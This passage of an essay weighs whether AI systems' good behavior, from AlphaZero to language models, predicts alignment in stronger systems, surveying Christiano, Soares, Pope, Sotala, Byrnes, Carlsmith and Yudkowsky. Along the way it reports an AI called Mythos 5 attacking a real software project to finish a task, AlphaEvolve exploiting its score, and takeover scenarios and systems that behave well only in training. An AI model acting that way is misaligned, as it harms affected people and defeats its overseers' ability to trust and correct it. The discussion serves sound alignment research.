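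Carlsmith, who thinks people worried about AI give too little weight to its good behavior, sees a similar problem with some of the encouraging evidence. Researchers who look inside language models often find concepts that people recognize, but he warns of serious selection effects, since recognizable concepts are presumably the easiest to find.

### What AlphaGo Zero suggested in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about misbehavior. He had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies.

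AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessor, yet it was superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, since centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a fast sorting algorithm. Such tools are superhuman at particular jobs, but he expected a system as broad as the world economy to need a complicated combination of many tools, so he considered the discovery of one more to be little evidence either way.

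The exchange is still relevant to premise 3. If abilities can jump within days, evidence about one system's behavior may be out of date by the time the next system arrives.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Zvi listed features that make Go unusually suitable for this kind of learning. The possible moves are limited and known, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and the rules define victory exactly. The fixed list of moves and the exact definition of victory also left AlphaGo and AlphaZero little room to misbehave.

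It is hard to tell in advance which features matter, even for another board game. A second reader, gjm, doubted that the method would suit chess, where counting pieces takes little computation and already gives a good idea of who is ahead. The reader expected a program like Stockfish to win on equal hardware by searching more positions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later, but gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw computing power. That might have explained the win, so the result did not settle the argument.

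In the same week as Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used AlphaGo Zero for a different purpose. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he treats it as a model for building capable systems that remain aligned, meaning that they keep trying to do what people want. As with AlphaZero, training teaches the network to imitate its own tree search. If A is the network and Amp(A) is the stronger player that results from adding the search, each round of training aims for

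new A ≈ Amp(old A).

The process converges when further amplification no longer changes the decisions, so that A = Amp(A). Outside Go, A might be a system that answers questions. Amplification could then mean breaking a hard question into easier ones, using A to answer each, and combining the answers.

Most reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and Christiano thinks it is unclear where to get one. His approach needs a way to improve a system while preserving its alignment. If the first version is aligned, and neither the amplification nor the training makes it misaligned, every later version will be aligned too.

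Christiano writes that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, though he suspects that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might. He is therefore optimistic about AlphaGo Zero's training loop but thinks its search would be less safe outside Go.

Yudkowsky later argued that AlphaGo's search stays directed at winning only because the rules provide an exact score at the end. He imagined a Go network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs but never receives the result of a game. A second network could learn to imitate the results of a long run, and a third could learn from the second. All of them would depend on the first network's evaluation of good play, and nothing would correct it. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the original thinker think indefinitely. He was more hopeful because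 he expected people with enough time to reach good enough answers.

### Natural selection as a guide to AI training

Soares's 2022 essay gives a reason to reject premise 3 that does not depend on Go. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about reasoning, and a system that learns them can apply them in new fields. Soares sees nothing similar that would move a system toward its designers' goals. Its abilities may therefore carry over to new situations while its good behavior does not, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

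His main illustration is human history, in which the reasoning that helped people survive in the wild later produced both physics and contraception.

AlphaZero is not a test of this prediction, because none of its networks carried its skill beyond a single game. If Soares is right, good behavior like AlphaZero's is expected before the dangerous change and is little evidence of what would happen afterward.

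Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human history is no evidence for this prediction. In terms of likelihoods, Soares treats the sudden rise of human abilities as probable if learning systems generally tend to take sharp left turns, and improbable otherwise. Pope thinks it was probable either way because of a peculiarity of evolution that AI training does not share, which would make the likelihood ratio about 1.

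The peculiarity is that brains learn far faster than evolution does. An animal learns throughout its life, but in Pope's account that knowledge disappears when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, that is still roughly 100,000 times as much as evolution adds. Human abilities therefore rose sharply once culture could pass knowledge on. AI developers can't get a similar jump this way, since they already spend most of their computing on training the model itself rather than on a slow outer search like evolution.

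A reply called *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* says that part of Pope's essay misleads readers about evolutionary history. It disputes the claim that each generation of animals loses everything it has learned. If other species also pass on skills, culture alone may not explain why humans advanced so suddenly.

Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but he sees no reason for alignment to fail at the same moment. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. One reader objected that those advances were fairly small and that the worry is about larger ones.

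Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises a different objection to the comparison, arguing that evolution did not really optimize people for reproductive success. The traits it favored varied with the environment, so contraception is not a clear case of a system abandoning its training goal. Sotala suggests that evolution may even be weak evidence that alignment carries over well to new conditions.

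In a discussion of this argument, Sotala contrasted evolution with AlphaGo, whose training always favored having more territory than the opponent. The other participant suspected that AlphaGo had still learned a collection of habits for different situations, not a general drive to win. Sotala agreed, but added that training would have pushed all those habits toward victory. KataGo's misjudgment of rings looks like one such habit failing in an unusual position.

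If Pope and Sotala are right that AI training is unlike evolution, pessimists lose one of their main examples. But that wouldn't support premise 3, because future systems could still be unlike AlphaZero.

### Judging, doing and learning without a referee

Millidge gives two reasons to expect good behavior to carry over: people have written a great deal about values, and it is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. A person who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still oppose making one. If a model learns such preferences, they should apply even to plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

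AlphaZero's clean record cannot confirm this argument, because AlphaZero learned nothing from human writing. The record and the argument are separate reasons for hope, and each needs its own support.

Go also suggests a limit to the claim that judging is easier. Anyone who knows the rules can work out who won a finished game, but experienced commentators could not tell at first whether AlphaGo's move 37 was brilliant or a mistake. A supervisor who has to approve an unfamiliar plan before seeing its results is in much the same position.

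Byrnes's 2025 review attributes much of the disagreement to how a system learns. He divides open-ended progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. His opening example is AlphaZero, which could keep improving without new human data because the rules of the game always determined which side had won. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is valid.

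People also make progress without such an automatic check. Mathematicians developed their subject long before computers could check proofs, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fit together. Byrnes calls this sense "discernment" and notes that it can improve with practice. He expects that AI systems will eventually have enough of it to make open-ended progress in law, economics, military strategy and business, where no program can check the answers.

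Such a system would keep giving itself new ideas and options. Optimists would be right only if its good motives survived a long series of changes that nobody could have included in its training. When Byrnes wrote, he thought public models could not yet select and accumulate ideas on their own to any significant degree, so their good behavior could not show whether good motives would survive such changes.

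The hard case is a system that has to decide for itself which of its ideas are good. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 came closer to this, since they built on one another's proofs. But an exact checker still selected the proofs, and the agents were working toward a known result.

Pope answers that a system can improve itself only while it judges outputs better than it produces them. In most fields, he argues, its scores would eventually stop tracking quality and it would stop benefiting. He calls board games extreme outliers in this respect, so Pope, a leading optimist, agrees with a more worried writer that AlphaZero had an unusual advantage. AlphaEvolve's exploits suggest that a search could instead keep raising a score after the score has stopped measuring anything useful, which is more worrying than stalling.

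Byrnes prefers an imaginary designer to natural selection as a comparison. The designer carefully chooses human drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today. The taste for sugar that once led people to good food now leads them to ice cream. The designer's tests were sound, but people later created conditions that the tests had not covered.

Unlike this designer, AI developers can supervise their systems while the systems run. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference but doubts the advantage will last. He argues that people can follow every step only while they supply much of the judgment themselves, and that there will be strong reasons to let AI systems work alone. One reader replied that progress has been gradual, so each generation of models should give some warning about the next. Byrnes agrees that the change may take a couple of years but expects people to waste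 that time.

### Strange motives and safe behavior

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the strongest claim against premise 3. As Carlsmith summarizes its argument, current methods will give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. The world that best satisfied these drives would be worthless by human standards. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so building one would be a catastrophe. On this view, good behavior in training is weak evidence about a system's goals, and a clean record from weaker systems would not be reassuring.

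Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay in November 2025, shares the suspicion that AI motives may be quite alien. But he thinks the argument concentrates too much on systems that want to shape the distant future, for which even a small flaw in values could be disastrous. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power. Those motives concern the system's own actions, and they don't have to match human values exactly.

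He also sees a difference between evolution and the training of language models. Early humans had no concept of reproductive success, so natural selection could not have made it their explicit goal. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and harmlessness early in training, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape their motives.

Carlsmith adds that the bad behavior seen so far has mostly served goals people can recognize, such as completing a task. The following year, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, probably to complete its task. The attack fits that pattern, but it also shows that an ordinary motive can lead to dangerous behavior.

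His main analogy is to image recognition. An image classifier may process pictures in an inhuman way and make absurd mistakes on images altered to fool it, yet still be reliable enough for everyday use. Similarly, an AI system with alien motives might only have to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue, not on every imaginable input.

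KataGo, a less reassuring example of the same idea, was reliable in ordinary use until researchers trained an opponent against it. Whether a system is safe therefore depends on who or what chooses its inputs. Attackers will look for inputs that make it fail, and a system that makes its own discoveries may reach some of them without any attacker.

The standard must also be much higher than for pictures. A classifier that mislabels one image in 10,000 is very useful. But if a system accepts one harmful opportunity in 10,000, and it meets 10,000 of them independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is

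1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved this. A system might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, or behave well only during training. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and it may have to behave safely the first time it is seriously tested. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems could work, but says that relying on smarter-than-human ones to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous". He wants any developers who have to rely on them to move quickly to some other arrangement.
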